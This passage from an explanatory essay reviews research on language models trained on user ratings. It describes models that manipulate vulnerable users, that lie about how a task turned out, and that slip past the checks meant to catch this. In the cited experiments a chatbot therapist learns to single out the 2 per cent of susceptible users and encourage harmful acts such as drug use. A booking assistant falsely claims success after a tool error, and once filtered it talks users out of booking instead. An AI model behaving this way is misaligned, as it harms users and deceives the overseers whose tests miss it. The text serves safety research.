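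The labels were available only because the researchers had built the agent, which chose a tactic before writing each reply and passed that choice to the interface. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them scored between 0.01 and 0.11. Smith and colleagues gave up on this approach and describe a reliable classifier as an open problem, but someone trying to monitor another company's system would have only the text.

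### When only a few users are susceptible

Average effects can also hide influence on a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

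Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information, including when that information did not describe them as gullible. It encouraged harmful behaviour with these users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented calculation shows how a designer could miss this. Suppose emotional pressure raises the rating by 0.3 for the susceptible 2 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.1 for everyone else. If the system pressures everybody, the average rating changes by

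$$0.02 \times 0.3 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.092.$$

The system can raise the average by 0.006 if it pressures only the susceptible users, but a designer who tested emotional messages on random users would conclude that it had no incentive to send them. Counting manipulative cues would not reveal the problem either. If every reply to a susceptible user contained a cue and no other reply did, the overall rate would be about 2 per cent, well below the 8.8 per cent that Gemini 3 Pro produced when it had only a goal.

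Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the targeted behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although it could improve the test scores. The experiments used small models and simulated feedback, so they do not show how many real users would reward such behaviour. Paid raters would be harder to target individually, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output.

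Blocking the path from emotional pressure to ratings would remove the reward for targeting susceptible users without requiring the designer to identify them. But the designer would need a measure of pressure that the system could not get around, and another of the experiments suggests that this could be difficult. In it, an assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

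The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An assistant that could book the ticket might ask the same question to be helpful. Dividing the message into accuracy and emotional force would not distinguish the two questions, because the wording and the facts about the weather could be identical.
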